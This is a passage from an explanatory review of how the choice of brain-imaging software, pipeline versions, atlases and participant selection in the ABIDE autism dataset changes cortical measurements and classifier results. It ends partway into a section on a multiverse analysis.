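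A program's estimate of cortical thickness depends on how it measures the distance between the inner and outer boundaries of the cortex. *Understanding the impact of preprocessing pipelines on neuroimaging cortical surface analyses* (Bhagwat, Barry and colleagues, 2021) compared three programs, FreeSurfer, CIVET and ANTs. FreeSurfer and CIVET both build a mesh for each boundary. At each point, FreeSurfer averages the shortest distance from the inner mesh to the outer one and the shortest distance back, as *Implementing ABCD studyⓇ MRI sequences for multi-site cohort studies* explains. CIVET measures the distance between linked points on the two meshes. If the meshes are parallel and 2.5 mm apart, but the linked points are offset by 1 mm along the surface, FreeSurfer's method gives 2.5 mm and CIVET's gives √(2.5² + 1²), or 2.69 mm. ANTs works on voxels instead of meshes. It warps the white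 matter outward until it fills the cortex, and calculates the thickness from the distance covered.

### Five tools on the same ABIDE scans

Bhagwat and colleagues processed ABIDE's first collection with five tools (FreeSurfer 5.1, 5.3 and 6.0, CIVET 2.1 and ANTs) and compared the results on an atlas with 31 regions per hemisphere. Using FreeSurfer 6.0 alone, they also compared that atlas with two finer ones, of 74 and 180 regions. They repeated every analysis under five quality-control procedures: no exclusions, a lenient visual check, a strict one, and two automatic outlier searches. This gave 40 combinations. The comparison of tools covered 778 people, 363 of them autistic, but the strict check left only 194.

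For each region, the researchers correlated the thicknesses measured by two tools in the same people. The average correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52 for pairs drawn from FreeSurfer, CIVET and ANTs, and between 0.83 and 0.89 for pairs of FreeSurfer versions. If the measurements follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.48 means that about 34 percent of people have a region that is thicker than the median with one tool and thinner than the median with the other. That share is about 16 percent at a correlation of 0.87, and would be 50 percent if the measurements were unrelated. The median correlation was lowest in parts of the cingulate cortex, on the inner face of each hemisphere, where it fell to 0.27, and it reached only 0.63 in the best regions.

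Quality control made no substantial difference to these correlations, so a few bad scans cannot explain them. Random error is also unlikely to explain them, since earlier studies found thickness measurements highly repeatable. The disagreement between tools seems to be systematic. *Synthesizing longitudinal cortical thickness estimates* (2022) is consistent with this, as it estimates that FreeSurfer's errors are less scattered than those of ANTs but further from zero on average. A constant offset does little harm if all scans are processed with the same program.

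Bhagwat and colleagues plotted people so that those with similar measurements lay close together, and the points grouped much more by software than by diagnosis. The choice of software also affected clustering, which researchers use to look for subtypes of a condition. With one common clustering method, agreement between tools on which people belonged together was only about 50 to 60 percent, and agreement between FreeSurfer versions was little higher. With another method, agreement was at least 96 percent, but a figure that high can also occur when nearly everyone falls into one large cluster.

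To see whether the disagreement changed the conclusions, the researchers used the measurements to study age rather than diagnosis. All five tools showed a thinner cortex in older people almost everywhere, with exceptions such as the insula in CIVET. The researchers also trained a random forest, a program that averages many decision trees, to predict each person's age. Without exclusions, the typical error was between 5.7 and 7.2 years whichever tool they used, but the regions the model relied on differed drastically between tools. The best predictions needed between 3 and 20 regions for controls and between 41 and 60 for autistic people.

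This can happen because the whole cortex thins with age, so many regions carry much the same information. The model can use one region in place of another with little loss of accuracy, and small differences in measurement determine which ones it uses.

The stable age predictions are weaker evidence than they seem. Ages in the sample had a standard deviation of about 8 years, so guessing the average age for everyone would have given an error of about 8 years. The model also received each person's sex and scanning site, which are the same whichever software is used. Site alone helps to predict age because ABIDE's sites recruited different age groups. Errors were smaller after stricter quality control, mostly 3 to 5 years, partly because the range of ages was narrower. Any effect of autism on thickness is probably smaller and more local than that of age, and Bhagwat and colleagues expect local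 effects to be more sensitive to the choice of tool.

The average correlation between FreeSurfer 6.0 and CIVET results was 0.52 in ABIDE and 0.66 in 1,108 people from the Human Connectome Project, a separate collection of brain scans. Mostly the same regions had the lowest correlations in both datasets, including the cingulate and the insula, which suggests that the algorithms cause much of the disagreement. The higher average in the Human Connectome Project suggests that the scans or the people matter too.

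### When the autism difference depends on the package

Katuwal and colleagues tested whether the choice of package changes the comparison between autistic people and controls. They started with all 1,112 scans in ABIDE's first collection and discarded 172 for poor quality and 64 because FreeSurfer or FSL failed to segment them. SPM did not fail on any scan. They processed the remaining scans, from 417 autistic people and 459 controls, with default settings in all three packages.

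Average grey matter volume differed greatly between packages, at 748 ml with SPM, 708 ml with FreeSurfer and 642 ml with FSL. Correlations between packages across people were 0.64 to 0.77 for grey matter and 0.81 to 0.93 for white matter, but only 0.49 for cerebrospinal fluid, for which only SPM and FSL report a total. Fluid is hard to measure on a T1-weighted image because it looks dark, as do dense bone and air.

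The table gives the average difference between autistic people and controls, adjusted for age, sex and site. A positive number means a larger volume in autistic people, and p is the probability of a difference at least that large if the groups did not truly differ.

| Volume | SPM | FSL | FreeSurfer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total intracranial | +1.3% (p = 0.04) | +0.9% (p = 0.32) | +0.5% (p = 0.60) |
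| Grey matter | +1.8% (p = 0.02) | +0.2% (p = 0.85) | +0.4% (p = 0.64) |
| White matter | +0.7% (p = 0.34) | 0.0% (p = 0.99) | −0.6% (p = 0.57) |
| Fluid | +2.0% (p = 0.01) | −0.7% (p = 0.47) | not reported |

A team using SPM would report larger brains with more grey matter in autism, and a team using FSL or FreeSurfer would report no significant difference. Katuwal and colleagues found that earlier studies using SPM also tended to report slightly more grey matter in autistic people, while results from studies using FSL or FreeSurfer were inconsistent.

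Two packages can estimate the same small difference between groups even if only one of the results is significant, so the researchers also tested directly whether the packages disagreed. The gap between SPM's and FSL's grey-matter volumes was 12 ml larger in autistic people than in controls (p = 0.003), and the gap between SPM's and FreeSurfer's was 10 ml larger (p = 0.004). At least one package in each pair must therefore measure the two groups differently. For total intracranial volume, the evidence of such a bias between SPM and FreeSurfer was weak (p = 0.18). Results were similar at a single site, New York University, so scanner differences are unlikely to explain the bias. Head movement might, since it may affect each package differently and autistic people tend to move more.

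To check the packages' accuracy, an operator traced the inside of the skull by hand in 25 people from the New York site. SPM's estimates of total volume were 2 percent too high on average, FreeSurfer's 2 percent too low and FSL's about 16 percent too low. FreeSurfer's errors also varied about twice as much from person to person as SPM's. Katuwal and colleagues take this as support for SPM's finding of larger brains in autism. But they had picked the 25 people for whom the packages disagreed most, and they did not trace grey matter. A package that is accurate on average can also err slightly differently in people with and without autism, and such a small difference would be hard to detect with 25 tracings.

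Even if SPM's estimate is correct, the group difference is of little use for diagnosis. It is about 14 ml of grey matter, while the standard deviation between people is 70 ml. If the groups were the same size and volumes were normally distributed, the best single cutoff would classify about 54 percent of people correctly.

### Comparing grey matter voxel by voxel

Voxel-based morphometry compares the amount of grey matter at every voxel, without using regions or meshes. The software first warps each person's grey-matter map to a template and smooths it. In *Choice of Voxel-based Morphometry processing pipeline drives variability*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2022) ran four such pipelines on two samples of healthy adults, of 200 and 494 people. Two pipelines came from FSL, one was CAT, an extension of SPM, and one was a custom combination of several packages. Every pair of pipelines scored below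 0.4 on an index of agreement where 1 is perfect.

The pipelines' maps of sex differences overlapped little. Of all the voxels where at least one pipeline showed significantly more grey matter in men, 11 percent appeared with CAT and both FSL pipelines, and 55 percent appeared with CAT alone. The custom pipeline showed no significant sex differences. All four pipelines showed grey matter shrinking with age, but their maps had almost no voxels in common. The pipelines still disagreed when all four used the same template.

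Zhou and colleagues also trained classifiers to recognise a person's sex, using 100 people for training and 100 for testing. When the training and test scans had gone through the same pipeline, accuracy ranged from 68 percent with the custom pipeline to 94 percent with CAT. Most classifiers still beat chance on scans from another pipeline. But the one trained on the custom pipeline's output was right for 50 percent of people when tested on output from one of the FSL pipelines, and for only 14 percent when tested on CAT's. With equal numbers of men and women, guessing would be right about 50 percent of the time. The classifier relied on a pattern that ran the opposite way in CAT's output, so reversing its labels would have made it right 86 percent of the time. A clinic that did not already know the correct labels could not detect this error.

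The participants were healthy, and sex has a much clearer effect on brain volume than autism does. The results show how badly a change of pipeline can disrupt a classifier, but not how much accuracy an autism classifier would lose.

Different packages may also capture different real information. *Choice of Processing Pipelines for T1-Weighted Brain MRI* (Delzant, Colliot and Couvy-Duchesne, 2025) compared pipelines from FSL, CAT and FreeSurfer on 39,655 scans from the UK Biobank, a health study of middle-aged and older volunteers. It estimated how much of the variation in traits such as smoking, diabetes and blood pressure the brain measurements could together explain. Measurements from an FSL pipeline and FreeSurfer combined explained 12.5 percent on average, about a third more than FSL alone and half more than FreeSurfer alone. FSL's coverage of the cerebellum, which FreeSurfer's surface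 measurements leave out, did not fully explain the gain.

Delzant and colleagues rated that FSL pipeline the best overall, but its measurements were also the most strongly related to possible confounders such as head motion, position in the scanner and body size. These accounted for a median of about 63 percent of the variation in the FSL measurements, compared with 32 percent for FreeSurfer's cortical thickness. This is a drawback for autism research, because Delzant and colleagues could adjust for these confounders in a very large sample, while autism studies are far smaller.

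### New versions, other computers and rounding errors

Updating a package can change its measurements too. *Reliability and comparability of human brain structural covariance networks* (2019) reports that moving from FreeSurfer 5.3 to 6.0 introduced about as much error as scanning the same person again, with the largest errors in cortical thickness. *Multisite test–retest reliability and compatibility of brain metrics* compares both versions with 7.1 and finds the lowest agreement in the cingulate, where the tools compared by Bhagwat and colleagues also disagreed most. More recently, FreeSurfer 8 changed the default processing, and users who want the old behaviour have to switch it back on.

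The same version of a software package can give different results on another computer. Computers round numbers after nearly every operation, and packages often take functions such as logarithms from the operating system's mathematical library. Two versions of that library can give results that differ in the last digit. The difference is usually harmless, but FreeSurfer's main workflow has 31 stages, and a tiny difference early on can push a voxel over a threshold or make a search for the best alignment stop at a different point. Gronenschild, Habets and colleagues (2012) tested this on 30 scans in *The Effects of FreeSurfer Version, Workstation Type, and Macintosh Operating System Version*. *Reproducibility of neuroimaging analyses across operating systems* attributes the differences they found between computers and between operating systems mainly to these libraries, and reports the same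 problem in FSL and, to some extent, CIVET.

The effect is sometimes large. *Accurate simulation of operating system updates in neuroimaging using Monte-Carlo arithmetic* (2021) cites cases where the same software outlined the same structure on two systems with an overlap score of only 0.6. If the two outlines were equal in size, 60 percent of each outline's voxels were shared. Containers, which package a program with its system libraries, make the result repeatable but do not remove the underlying instability.

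To measure that instability, researchers add random rounding errors on purpose and run the program several times. Each result z becomes

z + 2^(e − t) × ξ

where e is the exponent in the computer's representation of z, t is the number of binary digits of precision, and ξ is a random number between −½ and ½. The digits that stay the same across runs are the reliable ones. With this method, Gonzalez Pepe, Sivakolunthu and colleagues (2023), in *Numerical Uncertainty of Convolutional Neural Networks Inference for Structural Brain MRI Analysis*, found that FreeSurfer's flexible registration kept 13 reliable binary digits on average, or about four decimal digits. A neural network that does the same job kept 19, or nearly six. That makes the network more stable, though not necessarily more accurate.

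How much rounding errors matter depends on how much people differ. *New preprint (bioRxiv 2026)* (Chatelain, 2026) announces a study of Parkinson's disease that introduces a ratio of numerical variation to variation between people. Suppose the ratio of the two standard deviations is 0.2. With 400 people in each group and independent rounding errors, rounding shifts the difference between the group averages by about 0.2 × √(2/400), or 0.014 standard deviations. A single person's measurement isn't averaged with others, so if a diagnosis depended on whether one such measurement was above the median, about 9 percent of people would get a different answer when the program ran again with different rounding errors. A new software version is worse than rounding for group comparisons, because it can shift everyone's measurements in the same direction, and a larger sample does not reduce that shift.

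### Mixing packages and interpreting regions

FreeSurfer's developers tell users to process everyone in a study with the same version on the same operating system. If a team instead processed its autistic participants with SPM and its controls with FSL, the software alone could make the groups look different. In Katuwal and colleagues' study, the two packages' grey matter volumes differed by 106 ml, or 1.41 standard deviations. With that gap, a cutoff halfway between the two averages would separate the groups with about 76 percent accuracy even if their brains did not differ. Cross-validation would not expose the mistake, because the test scans would have the same flaw.

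The rule also applies between training and use. If a classifier flagged anyone with more grey matter than the SPM average, it would flag half the people measured with SPM but only about 9 percent of those a hospital measured with FSL. Such a mismatch can happen unintentionally, for example when someone trains a classifier on the FreeSurfer 5.1 measurements from ABIDE's shared processed release, which Bhagwat and colleagues used, and then measures new patients with a current version of FreeSurfer.

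Using one package keeps measurements comparable, but the regions a classifier relies on may still be specific to that package. *A Scientific Claim Stability Framework for Evaluating MRI Morphometry Pipelines* (Can, Tran and colleagues, 2026) compared FreeSurfer 8 with FastSurfer, a faster neural-network program, on identical scans from a study of Alzheimer's disease. It ranked regions for each package by how strongly their volumes related to diagnosis, age and other variables. The full rankings agreed closely, with a median correlation of 0.90, but the lists of top regions had a median overlap of only 0.098. Overlap is the number of regions on both lists divided by the number on either. For example, two lists of ten regions that share two would have an overlap of 2/18, or 0.11.

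Much of that disagreement seems to come from the scanners. Among scans with complete acquisition records, the overlap rose from 0.19 to 0.51 once Can and colleagues adjusted for scanner field strength and study phase. For cortical thickness, FreeSurfer and CAT agreed almost completely on the top regions, so changing the package does not always change which regions stand out. In autism, where the differences are small and the scans come from many sites, researchers need to see a region stand out with more than one package before they treat it as a finding about the brain.

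## Using ABIDE's shared preprocessed data

Many researchers who build autism classifiers download data that others have already preprocessed, most often ABIDE Preprocessed, which covers ABIDE's first collection. Two teams that use it can start from the same data, which removes one source of disagreement between their results. But the release includes many versions of each scan, so this works only if both teams choose the same version and the same people.

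### Why the release has several versions

The Preprocessed Connectomes Project began in 2011 with the aim of systematically processing public collections of brain scans and sharing the results. It started with the ADHD-200 sample, which has scans from 374 children and adolescents with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and 598 without it. The project offers the output of two functional pipelines and one structural pipeline for ADHD-200, and of four functional pipelines and three structural pipelines for ABIDE.

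Shared preprocessed data makes this work easier for machine-learning researchers outside brain imaging. They can start from files that give the average signal of each brain region as plain columns of numbers, without knowing how to align a brain to a template. These files are also much smaller than the images. According to the Preprocessed Connectomes Project, one person's processed resting scan takes up 30 to 200 megabytes, while a file of region signals takes up at most one. For all 1,112 people, that is 33 to 222 gigabytes of images, or at most about one gigabyte of region signals.

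The project's members offered several pipelines to let researchers compare preprocessing choices and to accommodate people who disagreed about the best one. Five teams therefore processed ABIDE with their preferred tools, as the Preprocessed Connectomes Project announced. Four pipelines handled the resting-state scans: C-PAC (short for Configurable Pipeline for the Analysis of Connectomes), NIAK (Neuroimaging Analysis Kit), CCS (Connectome Computation System) and DPARSF (Data Processing Assistant for Resting-State fMRI). Because researchers disagree about band-pass filtering and global signal regression, each team ran its pipeline four times: with both steps, with only one or the other, and with neither. The release then gives the average signals for the regions of seven atlases, which makes

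4 pipelines × 4 combinations of optional steps × 7 atlases = 112

versions of each person's region signals.

The atlases differ in how many regions they have, how those regions were defined, and how much of the brain they cover. AAL, one of the most popular, has 116 regions based on anatomy, which give 6,670 correlations per person. CC200 and CC400 have about 200 and 400 regions, and their makers grouped voxels whose signals rose and fell together in resting scans of 41 other people. The Dosenbach atlas consists of 160 spheres with a radius of 4.5 mm. Their total volume is about 61 ml, so this atlas leaves out most of the brain.

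Researchers who want to do their own noise cleaning can download a minimal version from C-PAC, with only slice-timing correction, realignment and warping to the template. For the structural scans, the release includes measurements from ANTs, CIVET and FreeSurfer 5.1, along with the complete FreeSurfer output of 284 files per person. Thickness measurements from these packages agreed only moderately in the comparison by Bhagwat and colleagues, so users of the structural data also have to choose between packages.

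### How the four pipelines differ

Each team kept the settings that its pipeline's developers had chosen. The table follows the documentation from the Preprocessed Connectomes Project.

| Step | CCS | C-PAC | DPARSF | NIAK |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First images dropped | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Slice-timing correction | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Brightness adjustment | Scale whole scan to a fixed mean | Scale whole scan to a fixed mean | None | Correct uneven brightness |
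| Motion regression | 24 columns | 24 columns | 24 columns | 1 column, plus scrubbing |
| White matter and fluid | Average signals | Five CompCor components | Average signals | Average signals |
| Slow drift | Straight line and curve | Straight line and curve | Straight line and curve | Set of cosine waves |
| Matching functional to structural scan | By tissue boundary | By tissue boundary | Rigid alignment | Rigid alignment |
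| Warping to template | FSL | ANTs | DARTEL | CIVET |

CCS differs from C-PAC in three of the eight rows and from DPARSF in three. NIAK differs from each of the others in at least six. If NIAK gives a different result, readers cannot tell from the comparison alone which step caused it.

NIAK's motion regression is the most distinctive. It reduces the six position estimates and their squares to the single time course that best explains their variance. If a child mainly nods, that time course may describe the nodding well, but the effects of smaller movements in other directions stay in the signal, though scrubbing partly makes up for this.

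The pipelines also remove different amounts of slow drift. NIAK removes everything slower than 0.01 cycles per second, which takes seven cosine waves in a six-minute scan. Its "unfiltered" data have therefore already lost the slow fluctuations that a band-pass filter would remove, but still contain the fast ones. The other three pipelines remove only a straight line and a simple curve fitted to each signal.

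NIAK's developers also smoothed the images before extracting measurements. According to the project's documentation, the other teams smoothed only the finished brain maps, though Fales and colleagues list DPARSF as smoothing the images too. Smoothing should matter most for the Dosenbach atlas, because a 6 mm smoothing width mixes a lot of outside signal into a sphere 9 mm across.

The first row of the table seems to matter less. Fales and colleagues dropped the first four images from the C-PAC and NIAK data and recalculated everyone's connectivity with the AAL atlas. The new values correlated with the old ones at more than 0.94 in every case.

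### Choosing a version and judging the scans

Users select a file by pipeline, combination of optional steps, atlas or other measurement, and participant, and each choice forms part of the file's address. For example, "filt_noglobal" marks data with band-pass filtering but without global signal regression. A spreadsheet lists each participant's diagnosis, age, sex and site, along with measures of scan quality.

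Software calculated some of these measures, such as mean framewise displacement and the percentage of images with more than 0.2 mm of movement. Three people also inspected the scans, according to the Preprocessed Connectomes Project's *Quality Assessment*. The first rater focused on the processed functional data, while the other two looked at the raw structural and functional images. Two of the three raters marked each scan "OK" or "fail", and the other could also choose "maybe".

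The project leaves the cutoff to the user, and suggests finding outliers by their distance from the middle half of the values. The first rater's verdict on the processed data also has only one column, rather than one for each pipeline. If one pipeline failed to align a person's brain scan and another succeeded, a single verdict would be wrong for one of them.

Many users leave these decisions to a download program and may not notice that its defaults select both a pipeline and a sample. Nilearn, a Python library for analysing brain images, by default fetches C-PAC data without filtering or global signal regression, and only for people who passed the quality assessment by all raters. BrainStat's *fetch_abide_data*, which downloads the CIVET thickness data, also requires approval from three raters by default, but leaves out the autistic participants unless the user asks for them.

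C-PAC has become the usual choice for classifiers. *MADE-for-ASD* (2024) adopts it for a fair comparison with earlier work, most of which had used it. But the label "ABIDE, C-PAC" in a results table does not fully identify the input, because studies differ in whether their C-PAC data has filtering and global signal regression. *Bias, Measurement Error, and Double-Dipping* (2026) uses data with both, *Core-Periphery Principle Guided State Space Model for Functional Connectome Classification* (2025) uses data with filtering only, and *Benchmarking External Generalization of SPD Matrix Learning for Resting-State fMRI Connectome Prediction* (2026) uses data with neither.

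### Why papers on ABIDE have different numbers of people

Few classification papers use all 1,112 people. A common sample is 1,035 people, 505 autistic and 530 controls. *ASD-DiagNet* (2019) reused this sample from an earlier study, and *MADE-for-ASD* attributes the reduction to preprocessing and quality control.

Another common sample size is 871 people, 403 autistic and 468 controls. It fits Nilearn's default quality check. *Benchmarking External Generalization* started with all 1,112 people and had 871 left after fetching C-PAC data through Nilearn. Other papers explain the total differently. *A heterogeneous graph convolutional attention network method* cites criteria for image quality and personal information. *Multimodal Connectome Fusion via Cross-Attention for Autism Spectrum Disorder Classification* (2026) cites incomplete brain coverage and inconsistent scanner information. *Detection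 of autism spectrum disorder using graph representation learning algorithms* states that the excluded people had no diagnostic label, which cannot be right, because ABIDE assigns all 1,112 people to the autism or control group.

*Multimodal Connectome Fusion* also reverses the group sizes, giving 468 autistic people and 403 controls. This may be only a slip in the text. If the labels were also reversed in the analysis, the reported sensitivity would be the specificity, and vice versa.

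Several other totals are in use:

- *Core-Periphery Principle* has 1,009 people, selected by quality scores. It reports 516 autistic people, which is 11 more than in the group of 1,035, so the smaller sample cannot be a stricter selection from the larger one unless its group sizes are reversed.
- *Assessing Multi-Site rs-fMRI-Based Connectomic Harmonization Using Information Theory* has 884 people with DPARSF data, because some files would not download.
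- *Adaptive Whole-Brain Dynamics Predictive Method* also uses DPARSF data, but has 746 people, partly because the others did not fit the requirements of its model.
- The *Benchmarking External Generalization* study went on to drop 28 of its 871 people. Of these, 25 were from Oregon and had only 78 images each, while the study required at least 100.

That last rule removed an entire site, since the site table in *A heterogeneous graph convolutional attention network method* has exactly 25 people from Oregon. The same table shows how unevenly the selection of 871 people affects the three sites described earlier:

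| Site | Autistic people / controls in ABIDE's first collection | Among the 871 | Share kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California Institute of Technology | 19 / 19 | 5 / 10 | 39% |
| Carnegie Mellon University | 14 / 13 | 6 / 5 | 41% |
| Kennedy Krieger Institute | 22 / 33 | 12 / 21 | 60% |
| All sites | 539 / 573 | 403 / 468 | 78% |

Overall, the selection removes 25 percent of the autistic people and 18 percent of the controls. It also changes how much a classifier can gain by recognising a site. A program that labelled everyone at the California site "control" would be right for 50 percent of the people there in the full collection, and for 67 percent of those who remain among the 871.

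Such differences can easily outweigh an improvement in the classifier. Suppose the group of 1,035 includes all of the 871, and a classifier is right for 70 percent of the 871 but only 55 percent of the other 164, whose scans are worse. Its accuracy on the larger group is then 67.6 percent. A paper that used the smaller group would report an accuracy 2.4 points higher with the same classifier.

The choice of pipeline also affects which participants have data. The Preprocessed Connectomes Project's code repository, *preprocessed-connectomes-project/abide*, contains a list of CCS outputs that the software never produced and a list of people whose data the team had to regenerate twice. Comparisons should therefore include only people with data from every pipeline being compared.

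Results are even harder to compare when a study changes both the people and the processing. *Beyond Anatomy* (2026) compares the 1,035 people, using C-PAC data, with a balanced group of 400 whose scans went through a manual FSL workflow. The atlas and testing method also differed, and the paper acknowledges that the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one factor.

A published list of participants would clear up most of this confusion. Di Martino, O’Connor and colleagues (2017), in *Enhancing studies of the connectome in autism*, ask everyone who publishes on ABIDE to supply one.

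### The same people in 56 versions

Fales and colleagues measured how much functional connectivity in the same people changes with the choice of version. They left out the data with global signal regression because that step is controversial, which left four pipelines, two filter settings and seven atlases, or 56 combinations.

Their sample was 282 right-handed controls with an average age of about 16. All had passed the manual inspection, had a mean framewise displacement of at most 0.2 mm, and had moved more than 0.2 mm in at most a quarter of their images. The researchers left out autistic people because brain networks vary more among them.

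The seven atlases have different regions, so the researchers needed a common set. They took 30 regions from an eighth atlas, which assigns them to seven well-known brain networks, and rebuilt each region from the overlapping parts of the other atlases. For example, eight AAL regions overlap a region at the front of the default mode network, which is most active when the mind is at rest. The researchers weighted each of the eight in proportion to how much of that region it covers, and the largest weight is 0.30. The 30 regions give 435 correlations per person in each combination.

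The researchers converted each correlation r to z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], which follows a bell curve more closely. They then fitted a mixed model to each of the 435 connections:

z = overall mean + site + person + pipeline + filter + atlas + interactions + error

The model gives each site and each person a separate baseline, so the remaining terms describe how different processing changes the same person's result. The interactions allow, for example, a pipeline's effect to depend on the atlas. For each term, the researchers report a sum of squares, which measures how much of the variation in z the term explains after accounting for the other terms.

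These are the averages for connections within the default mode network:

| Term | Sum of squares, all pipelines | Typical shift in z | Sum of squares without NIAK | Typical shift in z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pipeline | 331.6 | 0.14 | 9.0 | 0.03 |
| Atlas | 313.7 | 0.14 | 234.8 | 0.14 |
| Pipeline–atlas interaction | 46.4 | 0.05 | 3.6 | 0.02 |
| Filtering | 2.9 | 0.01 | 3.9 | 0.02 |

Dividing each sum of squares by the number of measurements and taking the square root gives the typical shift. There are 282 × 56 = 15,792 measurements with NIAK and 282 × 42 = 11,844 without it. The results are approximate because up to 14 people lacked usable data in some combinations. A shift of 0.14 would raise a correlation of 0.50 to 0.60, and a shift of 0.03 would raise it to 0.52.

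With all four pipelines included, pipeline and atlas matter about equally in this network, and filtering hardly matters. Without NIAK, the pipeline term almost disappears. The typical shift due to atlas stays the same, and the atlas term is smaller only because removing one of four pipelines removes a quarter of the measurements.

NIAK usually gave weaker connections than the other three pipelines. If those three agreed exactly, a typical shift of 0.14 would put NIAK about 0.33 below them, enough to lower a correlation from 0.50 to 0.21.

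Whether the pipeline or the atlas explained more depended on the brain network. The atlas explained much more than the pipeline in the sensorimotor network (1,681 against 751) and the visual network (1,138 against 354). In the frontoparietal network, the pipeline explained more (701 against 244). Once the researchers removed NIAK, the atlas explained far more than the pipeline in all seven networks. Adjusting for site with ComBat, a common harmonisation method, barely changed the results. In the default mode network, for example, the pipeline term became 326.0 and the atlas term 315.1.

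Fales and colleagues also measured how clearly each version showed the seven networks. They subtracted the average correlation between regions in different networks from the average correlation between regions in the same network. With the CC400 atlas and no filtering, the difference was 0.23 for C-PAC, 0.20 for CCS and DPARSF, and 0.03 for NIAK. With AAL, it was 0.08 for C-PAC, about 0.06 for CCS and DPARSF, and 0.01 for NIAK.

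This doesn't make CC400 the better atlas, because the method of comparison may favour it. As the researchers point out, its small regions can reproduce the shape of the 30 target regions more closely. The same problem probably inflates the atlas term in the mixed models, but it cannot explain NIAK's low values, because they appear with every atlas.

CCS, C-PAC and DPARSF are more consistent with one another, but not interchangeable. The researchers measured the distance between two networks from the same person as the square root of the summed squared differences across all connections. The most common distance between a CCS network and a C-PAC network was about 7, compared with 4.8 in simulated data without average differences between processing choices.

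The study does not show whether the choice of pipeline affects diagnosis. As with structural measurements, a shift that is the same in everyone does no harm if all the scans go through one pipeline. A pipeline does harm when it changes the measurements of autistic people and controls differently, or changes the order in which people rank. The study could not detect the first problem because its sample included no autistic people, and its sums of squares for average shifts do not measure changes in rank. The participants also lay unusually still. Since NIAK and the other pipelines handle head motion so differently, their results may well differ more for restless children.

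### NIAK's duplicate files

Fales and colleagues also found that NIAK's "filtered" and "unfiltered" files in the shared data were identical for every person they examined. Plots of signal strength by frequency confirmed that the filter had worked in the other three pipelines but not in NIAK, so both NIAK files hold unfiltered data. The researchers asked ABIDE's developers about this and received no reply.

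The sums of squares fit this explanation closely. If filtering changes nothing in NIAK, the average effect of filtering over all four pipelines should be 3/4 of the average over the other three. The sum of squares is proportional to the square of the average effect times the number of measurements. Including NIAK gives 4/3 as many measurements, so the sum with NIAK should be (3/4)² × 4/3, or 3/4, of the sum without it. The reported sums are 2.92 with NIAK and 3.88 without it, a ratio of 0.75.

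A study that treats the two NIAK files as separate pipelines therefore counts the same data twice, and only 49 of the 56 combinations are distinct. Because the two copies agree perfectly, they also make results look more robust to filtering than they are. The effect of filtering was still small without NIAK, so the conclusion that filtering matters little still holds, but only for average connectivity in these controls.

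Fales and colleagues did not use the files with global signal regression, so those files may or may not have the same fault. If they do, the release contains 98 distinct versions of the data rather than 112. If they don't, it contains 105. This matters for *Analysis of Functional Connectome Pipelines for the Diagnosis of Autism Spectrum Disorders* (Jiménez-Valverde, Maza-Quiroga and colleagues, 2022), which compared classifiers on data from all four pipelines with both filtering and global signal regression. If those NIAK files also lack the filter, the study compared unfiltered NIAK data with filtered data from the other pipelines.

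Users can check for the fault by comparing the two files for one person. They can also do their own filtering on the region signals. Averaging over voxels and filtering are both linear, so filtering the average gives the same result as averaging filtered voxels. An ordinary filter is unsuitable for a scan from which scrubbing has deleted images, because it assumes that the images are evenly spaced in time.

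### Benefits and limits of the release

The release lets researchers study autism classifiers without a brain-imaging laboratory. It also lets them compare two classifiers fairly. When both are given the same files for the same people, any difference in accuracy must come from the classifiers or how they were tested. The files are fixed, so researchers can repeat an old analysis without reinstalling old software.

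A release that doesn't change also keeps its errors. The NIAK error affects everyone who downloads those files, so ten papers that repeat a result from them are not ten independent confirmations. Their results may agree because they all contain the same error.

The software is also ageing. The release predates fMRIPrep, now one of the most widely used preprocessing programs, and NIAK's developers had stopped maintaining their pipeline by 2020. *Capturing functional connectomics using Riemannian partial least squares* (2023) still used the release's NIAK data, processed with version 0.7.1, for 172 people scanned at New York University.

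Old measurements are not necessarily wrong, but their age makes it harder to process new patients' scans in the same way as the training data, as with the FreeSurfer measurements. The project's code repository includes the settings file for C-PAC, but a hospital would also need the old versions of C-PAC and the programs it relies on.

Running the same pipeline on every site's data doesn't remove site effects either. In the data Fales and colleagues used, most sites took an image every two seconds, but scan length varied, with a mean of 6.3 minutes and a standard deviation of 2.3. Shorter scans produce fewer images and, as with censoring, this makes the correlations noisier whichever of the four pipelines a team uses.

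The largest remaining problem is that a team can try several of the 112 versions on several groups of people and report only the best result, all while using standard, public files. Saying "we used ABIDE Preprocessed" does little to rule this out. It helps much more if the team names the pipeline, optional steps, atlas and participants before testing the classifier.

### No equivalent for ABIDE II

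ABIDE's second collection does not seem to have a comparable release. ABIDE's *Available preprocessed datasets* lists two sets, one from the Preprocessed Connectomes Project and one made with a specialised method for reducing the data, and describes neither as covering the second collection. Jiménez-Valverde and colleagues excluded that collection from their study because ABIDE Preprocessed does not include it. Di Martino and colleagues released the second collection's images with the project's automatic quality measures, but do not describe a set of alternative pipelines.

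Partial versions do exist. G-Node's *reference-preprocessing*, a page on a neuroscience data-sharing service, lists both collections processed with FreeSurfer 6.0.0. *Fader Networks for domain adaptation on fMRI* (2020) used a "denoised" set of resting scans from 352 people at four sites in the second collection. Neither offers the four functional pipelines that make the first release useful for comparisons.

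The old settings may not suit the newer scans either. In the second collection, the time between images ranges from 0.475 seconds at one site to 3 seconds at others. Dropping the first four images, as CCS and DPARSF do, would remove 1.9 seconds of scanning at the first site and 12 seconds at the others. Some scanners had already discarded their first images.

This makes the second collection awkward to use for testing classifiers trained on the shared data. If a team trains on C-PAC files from the release and tests on scans it processed with newer software, both the people and the pipeline change, and either could cause a drop in accuracy. To separate the two effects, the team would have to run one pipeline on the raw scans from both collections. It would also have to leave out the follow-up scans in the second collection, which come from 38 people who were already in the first.

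## How much the choice of pipeline changes the classification

ABIDE shares differently processed versions of the same scans, so researchers can switch versions, keep the participants and classifier the same, and measure how accuracy changes. Reported results range from no detectable difference to a spread of more than 15 percentage points. The widest spreads come from studies that also varied the atlas and the connectivity measure, so they don't isolate the effect of preprocessing.

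### Hundreds of combinations on the same people

In a multiverse analysis, researchers run every combination of a set of defensible choices and report the whole range of results. Burkhardt and Gießing (2026), in *The Comet Toolbox*, ran one on the common ABIDE sample of 871 people. They used the four shared pipelines, with or without band-pass filtering and with or without global signal regression, three atlases, two measures of connectivity and two classifier settings, for a total of 192 combinations. The classifier was logistic regression, which gives each connection a weight and converts the weighted sum into a probability of autism. The two settings differed in how strongly they penalised large weights.

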